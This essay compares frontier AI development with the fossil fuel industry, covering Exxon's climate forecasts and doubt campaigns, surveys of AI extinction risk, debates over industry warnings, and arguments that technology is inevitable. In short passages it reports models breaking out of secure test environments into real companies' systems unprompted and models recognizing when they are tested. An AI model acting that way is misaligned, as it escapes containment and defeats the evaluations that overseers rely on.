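# AI, fossil fuels and other technologies pursued despite expected harm: the arguments about inevitability and collective action

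## What the comparison with fossil fuels claims

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Some people who run or work at these companies think later models could do enormous harm, including killing everyone, but keep building them. Climate reporters, AI safety researchers and critics of the companies have all looked for a precedent, and many have chosen coal, oil and gas.

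In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and published a post accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. It drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on making AI systems act as their makers intend, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Coxon had anticipated the question behind the fossil fuel comparison, "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" In a passage that TheWrap reprinted, Coxon answered that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic understand them but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. About a week later, the climate journalist Robinson Meyer compared Anthropic to Exxon,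 whose own scientists had warned its executives about global warming decades earlier, in Heatmap News' *Climate Is Looming Over the AI Existential Risk Conversation* (2026).

The comparison is not about AI's own effects on the climate, such as the electricity that data centres use or the emissions that result when oil companies buy AI tools to pump more oil. Volts' *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse* covers those emissions.

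### Five claims in one

"AI is like fossil fuels" is shorthand for at least five claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest.

1. People foresaw the harm. Some of the producers, or scientists on their payroll, expected serious damage and the companies carried on.
2. The benefits are real and go mainly to producers and users, while everyone shares the harm, including people who never bought the product.
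3. Competition punishes restraint. A company or country that holds back loses ground to the ones that don't, and the harm comes anyway.
4. Investment makes reversal costly. The more money, equipment and habit a society builds around a technology, the more it loses by giving it up.
5. The industry resists regulation, or bends it into a shape that suits the industry.

Whether people foresaw the harm matters mostly for deciding who is to blame, while competition and investment are reasons to expect a technology to go ahead even if nobody involved has bad motives.

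The claim about who benefits and who suffers rests on the idea of an externality, a harm or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who choose it. A wood stove warms the household that uses it, but the neighbours breathe some of the smoke. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay on the economics of AI risk, treats extinction as an externality and argues that politicians are unlikely to correct it. Politicians have little to gain from protecting the distant future, whereas a homeowner selling this year will still mend a roof due to fail in ten years, because the repair raises the price of the house.

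Extinction fits the definition of an externality less neatly than smoke does, because the developer dies too, whereas an oil executive in 1980 could expect to die before the worst of the warming. But there is still an externality when the developer shares the danger. Suppose a developer would accept a one-in-ten chance of death for a large enough reward. Building the system imposes the same risk on about eight billion other people, most of whom stand to gain much less and none of whom had a say.

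Expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability, as judged beforehand. If a kitchen fire would cost £50,000 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected harm is £50 a year, so a £20 smoke alarm is a good buy. In September 2026 an opinion piece in The Spectator Australia used the same reasoning to rank AI above climate change, citing a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of losing all humanity at one in twenty. A twentieth of eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths. The multiplication is correct, but the one in twenty is unreliable because it records opinion. Fire services can count past kitchen fires, but there are no past superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people) to count.

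A collective action problem is a situation in which each party, pursuing its own interest, helps bring about a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. For example, parents drive their children to school because traffic makes walking look dangerous, and the traffic is other parents doing the same. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking gave the climate version, that if the United States cuts emissions and China and India don't, the cut achieves little. Coxon's description of Anthropic has the same form. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why a worried researcher might stay at a lab (the salary is huge, and the lab would carry on without them), but says that this kind of explanation gives incentives too much weight.

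### Who makes the comparison, and what for

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), uses the comparison to assign responsibility. In "Agents of Doom", an article for BBC Future, he traced nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to a single source, which CSER's announcement quotes as "secretive, unchecked, power". In a later interview in the Burlington Gazette, *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he named the military-industrial complex, big tech and the fossil fuel industry as the groups he had in mind. He objects to blaming humanity at large, or human nature, for what a few organisations do.

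The number of culprits depends on whether one counts producers or users. Around a hundred producers supply the fuel behind most industrial carbon emissions, but billions of people burn it. Kemp counts the producers and sees a similarity with AI. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, counts the users and contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of frontier labs and a dozen or two states. Kemp's count is the right one for deciding whom to blame, but users also affect how hard it would be to stop, because they vote and would feel the loss.

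A second set of critics compares the two industries' conduct. Ismael Kherroubi Garcia, who runs a network for responsible AI, argues in *The Fossil Fuels Playbook for Big Tech* (2026) that large technology companies have copied the oil industry's "playbook". He compares the oil industry's Smoke and Fumes Committee, which researched the effects of its members' products and kept the results private, with the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon set up in 2016 with academic and non-profit members. Several of those members later concluded that they were there to lend it legitimacy. He also compares a $3.5 million competition for optimistic science fiction, which Google launched with a partner, to films that Shell and BP paid for. The comparisons are imperfect, since a secret committee is rather different from a public partnership with disappointed members, but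 they do show companies paying to influence what people think of their products.

These parallels show little that is specific to fossil fuels. Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, draws much the same lesson from tobacco. If the comparison works as well with tobacco as with oil, then the charge that AI companies follow an old industry playbook is about large companies that fear regulation, and it would hold even for a product that threatened nobody's survival.

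Some of these critics don't believe the extinction warnings. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI impress investors and distract from the environmental damage the companies do now. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's method. Cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research, whereas AI companies fill the debate with future dangers. The futurist Alex Steffen thinks that AI and climate are similar crises, but he too finds that the parallel fails on this point. In *Is AI digital coal?*, Steffen (2026) asks readers to imagine Exxon in 1972 boasting that its oil would melt the ice caps.

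People who agree that AI resembles oil may have different harms in mind. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathers 1,725 entries from 74 earlier lists of AI risks and sorts them into seven domains. The entries cover privacy, weapons and the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, among other risks. Evidence that AI firms concentrate wealth as oil firms did is not evidence that AI will kill anyone, or vice versa.

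AI safety writers mostly use the comparison to draw lessons about strategy. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, written in the months after the 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI development, treats both as problems to which many parties contribute and which governments will have to coordinate. It recommends patiently building organisations, winning small victories, and having policies ready when technical solutions arrive. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, suspects that in both fields political will is scarcer than technical fixes. The blogger Scott Alexander used the comparison as a provocation. His Astral Codex Ten post *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* asks readers to imagine Exxon and Greenpeace as one happy community whose members go to the same parties, which is roughly how he saw AI companies and AI safety researchers.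 Although the comparison makes this arrangement look absurd, he mostly defended it, arguing that a campaign of shame would slow the companies that respond to shame and give the lead to the rest.

### The case that the benefits outweigh the harm

Others accept much of the comparison but conclude that both technologies are worth building. In *The Moral Case for Fossil Fuels* (2014), Alex Epstein weighs all the effects of coal, oil and gas on human life and finds that the benefits far exceed the damage. Cheap energy runs farms and hospitals, and powers the heating, cooling and construction that protect people from the weather. Even people who dislike the industry can accept much of this. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God*, which shows little affection for oil or AI companies, calls fossil fuels "the foundation of modernity" and cites the 2026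 closure of the Strait of Hormuz as an example of what happens when supplies stop abruptly. A government that had foreseen global warming in 1850 and banned coal would have given up most of the industrial growth that followed. On this view, the precedent is encouraging because a society can build a technology, grow rich from it, and use the wealth and knowledge to repair the damage. The repair is late but under way, since solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, according to Second Thoughts.

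Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, makes the corresponding case for AI. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) forecasts large gains in science, medicine and education, and dismisses the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity as a category error. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from the same year, he argues that slowing AI will cause deaths that faster AI would have prevented. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a campaigner, concedes that this argument has force. AI's promised benefits include a cure for cancer, which nobody promised from fossil fuels, and the size of those benefits makes restraint harder to argue for than anything the climate movement had to defend.

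Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, *L* the loss if it happens and *B* the gain if it doesn't. Building AI has a higher expected value than never building it when (1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*, or equivalently when *B*/*L* > *p*/(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.1, the gain has to exceed one ninth of the loss. Someone who thinks that successful AI would double the value of everything humanity has, so that *B* = *L*, should accept any risk below one half. An optimist about the benefits can therefore accept the frightening estimates of risk and still want to build.

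But most people who want restraint want delay, so "never" is an odd alternative to test against. Suppose that waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe from *p* to *q*, and that *D* is the loss from benefits arriving late. Waiting is better when (*p* − *q*)(*B* + *L*) > *D*. With *B* = *L* again, and a delay that reduces the risk from 10% to 5%, waiting is better if *D* is less than a tenth of *B*. Andreessen's point still counts, because *D* includes the serious loss to anyone who dies before a cure arrives. The remaining dispute is about whether a delay would reduce the risk. If it wouldn't, *p* equals *q* and waiting only loses *D*.

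Both sums add up gains and losses across everyone, so they leave out the complaint about who gains and who loses. Islanders who burned hardly any coal can lose their homes to rising seas even if the world as a whole gets richer.

They also treat the technology as a single thing to accept or reject as a whole. One can think that burning coal was worthwhile in 1850 and that building a new coal plant today is a mistake. Hubinger makes a similar distinction within AI. In remarks reproduced in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he called the risk from present models low and said that he feared superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. The benefits of today's models don't settle whether to build superintelligence.

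Building first and repairing later also works only if people survive to make the repairs. Warming gets worse by tenths of a degree and, according to Second Thoughts, could not plausibly kill everyone, whereas an AI catastrophe might be sudden and final. Andreessen would say that no such catastrophe is coming. The disagreement is then about the value of *p*, which can't be determined from the history of coal.

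### What an analogy can establish

An argument from analogy takes a conclusion that holds in one case and applies it to another because the two are alike. However many likenesses there are, the conclusion transfers only if its cause is present in both cases. Suppose the radiators in a flat go cold and the neighbour upstairs wonders whether to expect the same. The two flats may have the same layout, windows and landlord, but these likenesses don't help answer the question. The neighbour will lose heating too if the boiler they share has broken, but not if the tenant downstairs forgot to pay a bill.

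Fossil fuels are hard to abandon because nearly everything runs on them. The New Republic calls this the most important difference between the two industries, since the world does not run on language models and almost everyone can remember life without them. AI may still become hard to give up because of the money already invested in it or the jobs that come to depend on it, but that claim needs separate evidence.

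Whether the comparison holds for resistance to regulation depends on why that resistance worked for oil. Oil companies may have delayed climate laws by keeping the public in doubt, or by spending money and lobbying. AI executives who publicize the danger of their technology have given up the first method, but their warnings make much less difference to the second. The New Republic gives some support to the lobbying explanation. It reports that several oil producers endorsed an effective global agreement before the 2015 Paris climate talks, that many backed a carbon tax with no practical route into law, and that even the greener ones kept lobbying against rules they disliked.

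Exxon's researchers were right about global warming, but that is hardly any evidence that Anthropic's are right about AI. Anyone who picks fossil fuels as the precedent picks a case in which the warnings came true. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025) notes that the book cites leaded petrol and Chornobyl as risks that people ignored, and counters with Malthus's forecast of catastrophic overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. As Shariatmadari also says, a serial doom-monger can still be right. But Exxon's scientists were right because carbon dioxide traps heat, which other scientists could measure. Second Thoughts lists the lack of any such measure for AI risk among the ways in which AI is the harder problem.

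The remedy for fossil fuels may not work for AI either. Clean energy spread partly because it became cheaper than dirty energy, so even buyers who didn't care about the climate chose it. Second Thoughts says safe AI is unlikely ever to have that advantage over unsafe AI, and suggests that the limits on nuclear proliferation may be a better model.

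## What oil companies and AI companies knew and said

Whether a company deserves blame for carrying on depends partly on how good its evidence was. A measured harm has already happened and been recorded, such as floodwater in a kitchen. A well-modelled forecast predicts a harm from causes that people understand and can check. For example, if the gauges upstream are rising, the river will probably reach the kitchen tomorrow night. A contested possibility is a harm that competent people disagree about because nobody has a tested way to work out its probability, such as the collapse of a dam with a new design.

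Global warming went from a possibility to a measured effect in about forty years. In 1959 the physicist Edward Teller warned the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's largest trade association, that burning fossil fuels could melt the ice cap and put New York under water. Supran, a scholar of disinformation, recounted the episode in testimony to the US Senate (2024). By the early 1980s Exxon had forecasts of how much the planet would warm and when. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, found a "discernible human influence on global climate". Human extinction by AI is still a contested possibility in late 2026.

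### Exxon's forecasts

In 2015 journalists uncovered memos in which Exxon's scientists had warned executives about global warming since at least 1977. The memos included graphs, which Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked against the temperatures that followed in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by the company's scientists for forecasts that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels used to predict them. Twelve documents, from 1977 to 2003, contained 16 such forecasts. The company's scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the forecasts, usually with academic co-authors, and had taken the other four from outside research.

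The simplest check is to compare the predicted warming per decade with the actual warming up to 2019. But a forecast can also miss because its author misjudged how much fuel people would burn, which isn't a mistake about the climate. To allow for this, Supran and his co-authors also calculated how strongly temperature responds to radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap:

iTCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

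Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide (3.7 watts per square metre). The result, the "implied transient climate response", is roughly the warming that doubling would cause. On either measure, a projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero.

Ten of the 16 projections (63%) passed the test on warming per decade, and 12 (75%) passed the test on the response to forcing. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of the same forecast. Counting each forecast once, 10 of 12 (83%) passed the first test and 9 of 12 (75%) passed the second. The study's headline range of 63% to 83% spans the lowest and highest of these four percentages.

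This test is fairly forgiving, because a forecast with wide error bars is hard to contradict. The study therefore also gives each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no warming. If the world warms by 0.8 degrees, a forecast of 0.6 degrees removes three quarters of the error and scores 75%. The 16 projections averaged 67% for temperature over time, and those from Exxon's own models averaged 72%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Exxon's earliest projection, from 1977, overestimated the warming and, on the forcing measure, did worse than a forecast of no change.

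The agreement between Exxon's scientists and outside researchers is better evidence of how confident an Exxon manager should have been in 1982 than the scores, which nobody could calculate until the warming had happened. Exxon's projections averaged 0.20 °C of warming per decade, which matched those of academic and government researchers within the margin of error. Exxon's scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC's finding came in 1995. A 1982 briefing with one of the projections circulated widely among Exxon's managers.

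The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the study, according to its catalogue record, and two of its authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. These ties are a reason to check their work, and others can do so because the internal documents are in public archives.

### What the oil industry told the public

Exxon shared its climate science with other scientists but deceived the public about climate change. Its researchers published in journals, and one of them contributed to an IPCC report.

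Manufactured doubt is a deliberate effort to make the public think a scientific question is more open than it is. Supran quotes an Exxon plan from 1988–89 to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 1991 coal and electricity companies aimed to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". Exxon, Chevron and the American Petroleum Institute helped devise a 1998 plan that defined victory as the moment when average citizens recognized uncertainties in climate science.

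In studies from 2017 and 2020, Supran and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes compared forty years of the company's private and public communications. In its internal documents and scientific papers, the company overwhelmingly acknowledged that global warming was real and caused by people, while in most of its public communications it promoted doubt. The researchers counted at least 45 advertisements and other public statements from 1996 to 2017 that contradicted mainstream science.

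The comparison is weakened by the fact that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. The internal research was Exxon's, and some of the advertisements were Mobil's. But Mobil belonged to an industry task force that followed climate research from 1979 to 1983, so it almost certainly knew about that research, and some of the clearest contradictions came after the merger. In 2000 ExxonMobil claimed in a New York Times advertisement called "Unsettled Science" that scientists could not attribute the recent warming to human causes. The IPCC had done so five years earlier, in a report to which the company's own chief climate scientist had contributed. In 2015 the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said the models weren't good enough to predict how the effects of 600 parts per million of greenhouse gases would differ from those of 450, although Exxon's 1982 projection had put the difference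 at 1.3 °C.

ExxonMobil rejects the charge. Its chief executive, Darren Woods, told Congress in 2021 that the company's public statements had always been consistent with the general consensus among scientists. For about three years, the company also ran a social media campaign that accused Supran and Oreskes of producing "manufactured" science for a political campaign. Supran says that even in its formal critique of their work, ExxonMobil did not dispute how they had classified any statement. He is hardly neutral, but the 2000 advertisement is on record and is inconsistent with what Woods told Congress.

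The industry also paid others to spread doubt. According to Supran, ExxonMobil gave $39 million to 73 organizations that denied climate science between 1992 and 2017. Fossil fuel interests spent $2 billion on lobbying Congress between 2000 and 2016, ten times as much as environmental groups did.

### What AI companies and researchers have said

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty, includes similar remarks from company leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat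 to the continued existence of humanity". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10% to 25%.

A wider group of researchers gives estimates of a similar size. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed them four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024, with results released in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,052 (10%) replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies. The main question was how likely progress in AI was to lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10%, twice that of the 2023 round, and the mean was 18.3%. These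 figures also cover futures in which everybody survives but permanently loses control, so they are not estimates of extinction alone.

Nine in ten of the people invited did not answer, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to this objection for the 2023 round. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered a question reached the end. People who had hardly thought about the social effects of superhuman AI gave a median answer of 5%, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that a few activists didn't produce the result. It is a weaker response to the objection that the questions themselves were slanted. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American,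 for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed a summer 2024 survey of 4,260 researchers that did not ask for probabilities. When asked what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3% gave an answer about existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. Another 4% named alignment and control, meaning the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, the share of the 99,516 invited researchers who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at about 4% because it counts only those included in the analysis. By that measure, the response rate for AI Impacts' own newest round is 8%.

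The 3% and 10% figures can both be accurate. A driver may worry most about the cost of repairs and still know that a crash could be fatal. But a one-in-ten chance of losing everything is a large risk to rank below misinformation, so some respondents probably don't act on their own estimate, or gave it without much thought.

The researchers' answers also varied too widely for their median to be treated as a measurement. In 2023, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). People who forecast for a living or a hobby tend to give lower figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 exercise in which superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.38%, while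 AI experts put it at 3%.

Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", in a post quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. That is high compared with the estimates of the expert panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which answered in May and June 2026. Assuming rapid AI progress, the panel's median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, and 10% by 2100. Assuming slow progress, the figure for 2100 was 2%. Hubinger gave a higher probability to a much worse outcome within a much shorter time. A 10% figure from an earlier AI Impacts survey, which Nolan calls close to Hubinger's, is less comparable because it had no ten-year limit and included disempowerment. The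 Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks such claims fail a basic scientific requirement. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she says they have to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong. Exxon's forecasts were falsifiable because each year's temperature could count against them. Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction is almost impossible to test this way. If everyone is alive in 2036, he can say that this was the likelier outcome, and after an extinction nobody would be left to check his estimate.

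Parts of the argument can be tested, though, and some have been. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that models from several developers had broken out of secure test environments and into real companies' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. Those break-ins are measured harms, but people disagree about whether they are early signs of something that could end humanity.

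### Sincere warning, marketing or lobbying

Exxon had a good forecast of global warming but paid for advertisements that cast doubt on it. People at several AI companies warn the public about AI without a comparable forecast, while their employers train the next model. In the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

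The simplest explanation is that the people giving the warnings mean them. Coxon told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which he accused in the same post, so he had something to lose there too. He also said that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press and express fear in private. If that is true, AI companies resemble Exxon in that people inside were more alarmed than the company's public statements suggested.

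Some evidence also comes from people without a commercial interest in AI. Grace and colleagues report that in 2016, long before ChatGPT, researchers already gave a median probability of 5% to extremely bad outcomes. AI Impacts thinks that the newest survey has too few respondents from frontier companies, which now publish less, so the 10% median comes mostly from researchers elsewhere.

Sincere people can still be wrong. Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. That may be because they know more, but people who think AI will be enormously powerful are also the most likely to join an AI company early and rise in it. Senior staff would then be more alarmed even if the alarm were mistaken. O'Donovan and colleagues warn against relying on the risk assessments of people with financial or political stakes in the technology.

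Marketing is a weak explanation for the warnings individual employees wrote, though it may help explain why a company tolerates them, since a warning can be both honest and good for business. The argument for it is that saying "our product could end the world" boasts about the product's power. Axios reported that many people read Hubinger's post this way because it came weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The timing is suspicious, but a company using danger to sell itself would also want to say it had the danger under control. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan for solving alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. The post also gave politicians a reason to act against the company's interests. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, called a briefing for other senators on AI's dangers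 the following week.

The most serious charge is that companies warn about their products and then fight the laws that would bind them. JB Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, made this charge after dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, published an open letter about AI-driven cyberattacks. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* quotes Branch as saying that big technology firms cannot "fight tooth and nail against meaningful regulation" and then cry for help. Branch said the industry had argued for years that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. The same article cites a Wall Street Journal report that technology companies which had given heavily to Donald Trump were hurrying to donate to Democrats before the 2026 midterm elections,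 partly because they feared subpoenas.

Branch's charge would be stronger if it listed which company opposed which bill. Instead, it treats the whole industry as one actor. The donations show that companies are buying protection, but not what they think about extinction. Supran could give a figure for the oil industry's lobbying and name the treaty it campaigned against, whereas the case against the AI companies that signed the letter is less specific.

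The policies a company asks for are a better guide to its intentions than how frightened it sounds. The cyberattack letter called on governments to fund cyber defence and to give hospitals and water utilities access to capable defensive AI. Some of the signatories sell AI, so the warning could bring them customers. Like the oil producers' support for a carbon tax that had no path to becoming law, the letter required very little sacrifice from the companies. By contrast, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that he favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules that might make every AI company move at a more considered pace. Nolan also reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a July letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Rules like these would require some sacrifice from the companies. OpenAI can be judged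 by whether its lobbyists support a bill that does what Pachocki recommends.

AI researchers disagree about whether to slow down. In AI Impacts' newest round, Portfolio reports, 34% said faster progress would make them most optimistic, 34% said slower progress, and 29% said the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a more recent survey in which over half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. Opinion may have shifted after two years of rapid progress, or the second survey may have reached different people. Either way, a company that opposes a slowdown can't claim the whole field's support.

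### Whether anyone can conceal a harm that has not happened

Guest argues that AI companies, like cigarette makers, are "knowingly" misleading people to sell products, and that they pay for research and institutes in ways that create conflicts of interest. In the 1990s Philip Morris ran a ten-year campaign for "sound science" to create controversy over evidence that environmental toxins cause disease. The funding parallel is reasonable, but it shows a motive and a method, which isn't enough to establish that AI companies mislead people knowingly. Historians can say that tobacco companies did because lawsuits forced the companies to hand over their internal documents. Guest's main evidence about AI companies is their funding of researchers and the record of other industries.

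One objection to all such comparisons is that nobody can conceal a harm that has not yet occurred. Smokers were already dying when cigarette companies denied the link, whereas no AI has caused an extinction. But a company can also misrepresent its forecast of a harm, and much of the warming was still to come when Exxon planned in 1988 to stress the uncertainty. If an AI company has no reliable forecast of extinction, it can at most hide how worried its staff are, and several of them have recently described their worries in public.

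The objection does not hold for evidence that companies already have. Coxon told Axios that models now recognize when people are testing them, and that this is a daily part of working with them. A company could easily keep such results to itself, along with a break-in during a test or a safety check that it skipped. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with rivals, though he expected pressure to do so. His account covers four months at one company. Exxon's 1977 memos did not become public until 2015, so the lack of similar documents from AI companies in 2026 is only weak evidence that there are none.

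## What it means to call a technology inevitable

Jacob Coxon attributed to people at Anthropic the belief that they must get to powerful AI first. That belief only makes sense if somebody is going to get there. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that somebody will. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they write that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses now. In their view, the only choice left is whether to speed up full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

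Calling a technology inevitable means claiming that it will be built whatever any particular person, company or state decides. This claim usually rests on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. People argue for inevitability in at least four ways, based on the order of inventions, the number of inventors, competition between societies, and what happens in the very long run.

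### Four arguments for inevitability

In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner argued that inventions come in a fixed order along "one and only one grand avenue of advance", with the steam mill after the hand mill, the hydroelectric plant after the steam mill, and nuclear power after electricity. His evidence was that inventors often reach the same idea at the same time, that technology rarely leaps ahead (nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500), and that scientists can say roughly what will be possible in 25 or 50 years. He thought the order was fixed because people can't apply knowledge they don't have or build what their workshops can't make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, struggled to fit a piston to a cylinder because a steam engine needs large, accurate iron castings, which require a metalworking industry.

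Heilbroner limited the claim to societies that want to develop productive technology, and he admitted that he knew of no empirical studies to support it. He also accepted that society influences which inventions catch on. For example, manufacture from interchangeable parts failed in France and England, where neither governments nor buyers took much interest, but succeeded in the United States, which had government support, expensive labour and no guilds.

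The wheel is a good counterexample to the idea that technology develops along a single path. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never on carts. The Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but had no wheeled vehicles. The usual explanation is that Mesoamerica had no animals to pull a cart. Drago replies that a person can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas used llamas to carry loads but not to pull carts. Llamas in the Andes are weak evidence about carts in Mexico, but the lack of wheelbarrows is harder to explain. Whatever the reason, these societies built large cities without a machine that a European would have expected to come early in the development of technology. Some inventions must come before others, but many different orders are still possible.

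The argument from multiple discovery is that no particular inventor is necessary, because someone else was about to invent the same thing. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. At least six men, for example, claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed (quoted in Kelly 2010). In the well-known case of the telephone, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for nearly identical designs on 14 February 1876. Bell's was the fifth filing that day and Gray's was the thirty-ninth.

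The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. He thought that multiples, or discoveries made independently by more than one person, were the normal case and that discoveries made only once needed special explanation. A list of multiples can't establish that, because it leaves out inventions that only one person or society made. Roman concrete may be one such invention. According to Drago, builders lost the recipe for nearly two thousand years, and nobody else discovered it in that time.

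Even if every invention had several inventors, that would show only that each inventor was dispensable, not that all of them were. If Bell had never worked on the telephone, Gray would still have had one. But a law or a collapse in funding that drew most researchers away from a problem would remove their attention, one of the two conditions Merton thought made a discovery likely. Multiple discovery is therefore a strong reason to doubt that one scientist could have prevented AI, but a much weaker reason to doubt that governments could.

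Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, explains inevitability through competition. Historians who reject determinism often say that technology merely opens a door. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe accepted this and added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups may ignore a new technology, but once one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group. Japan's rulers had restricted foreign technology for centuries when American steam warships arrived in 1853 and forced the country to open to trade. Within fifteen years, Japan was rushing to catch up.

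Japan is evidence for Dafoe's argument, but it also illustrates the argument's main condition. Its policy of limiting technology lasted for centuries because no stronger rival was near enough to punish it. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that states adopt technology to avoid attack or coercion, and that the pressure on them depends on how power is distributed among states. If they are right, this pressure varies from one period to another, and an agreement that made rivals feel safer would weaken it. The process also requires one state to adopt the technology first. Mesoamerican states fought each other for centuries without having to adopt carts, because none of their rivals used them.

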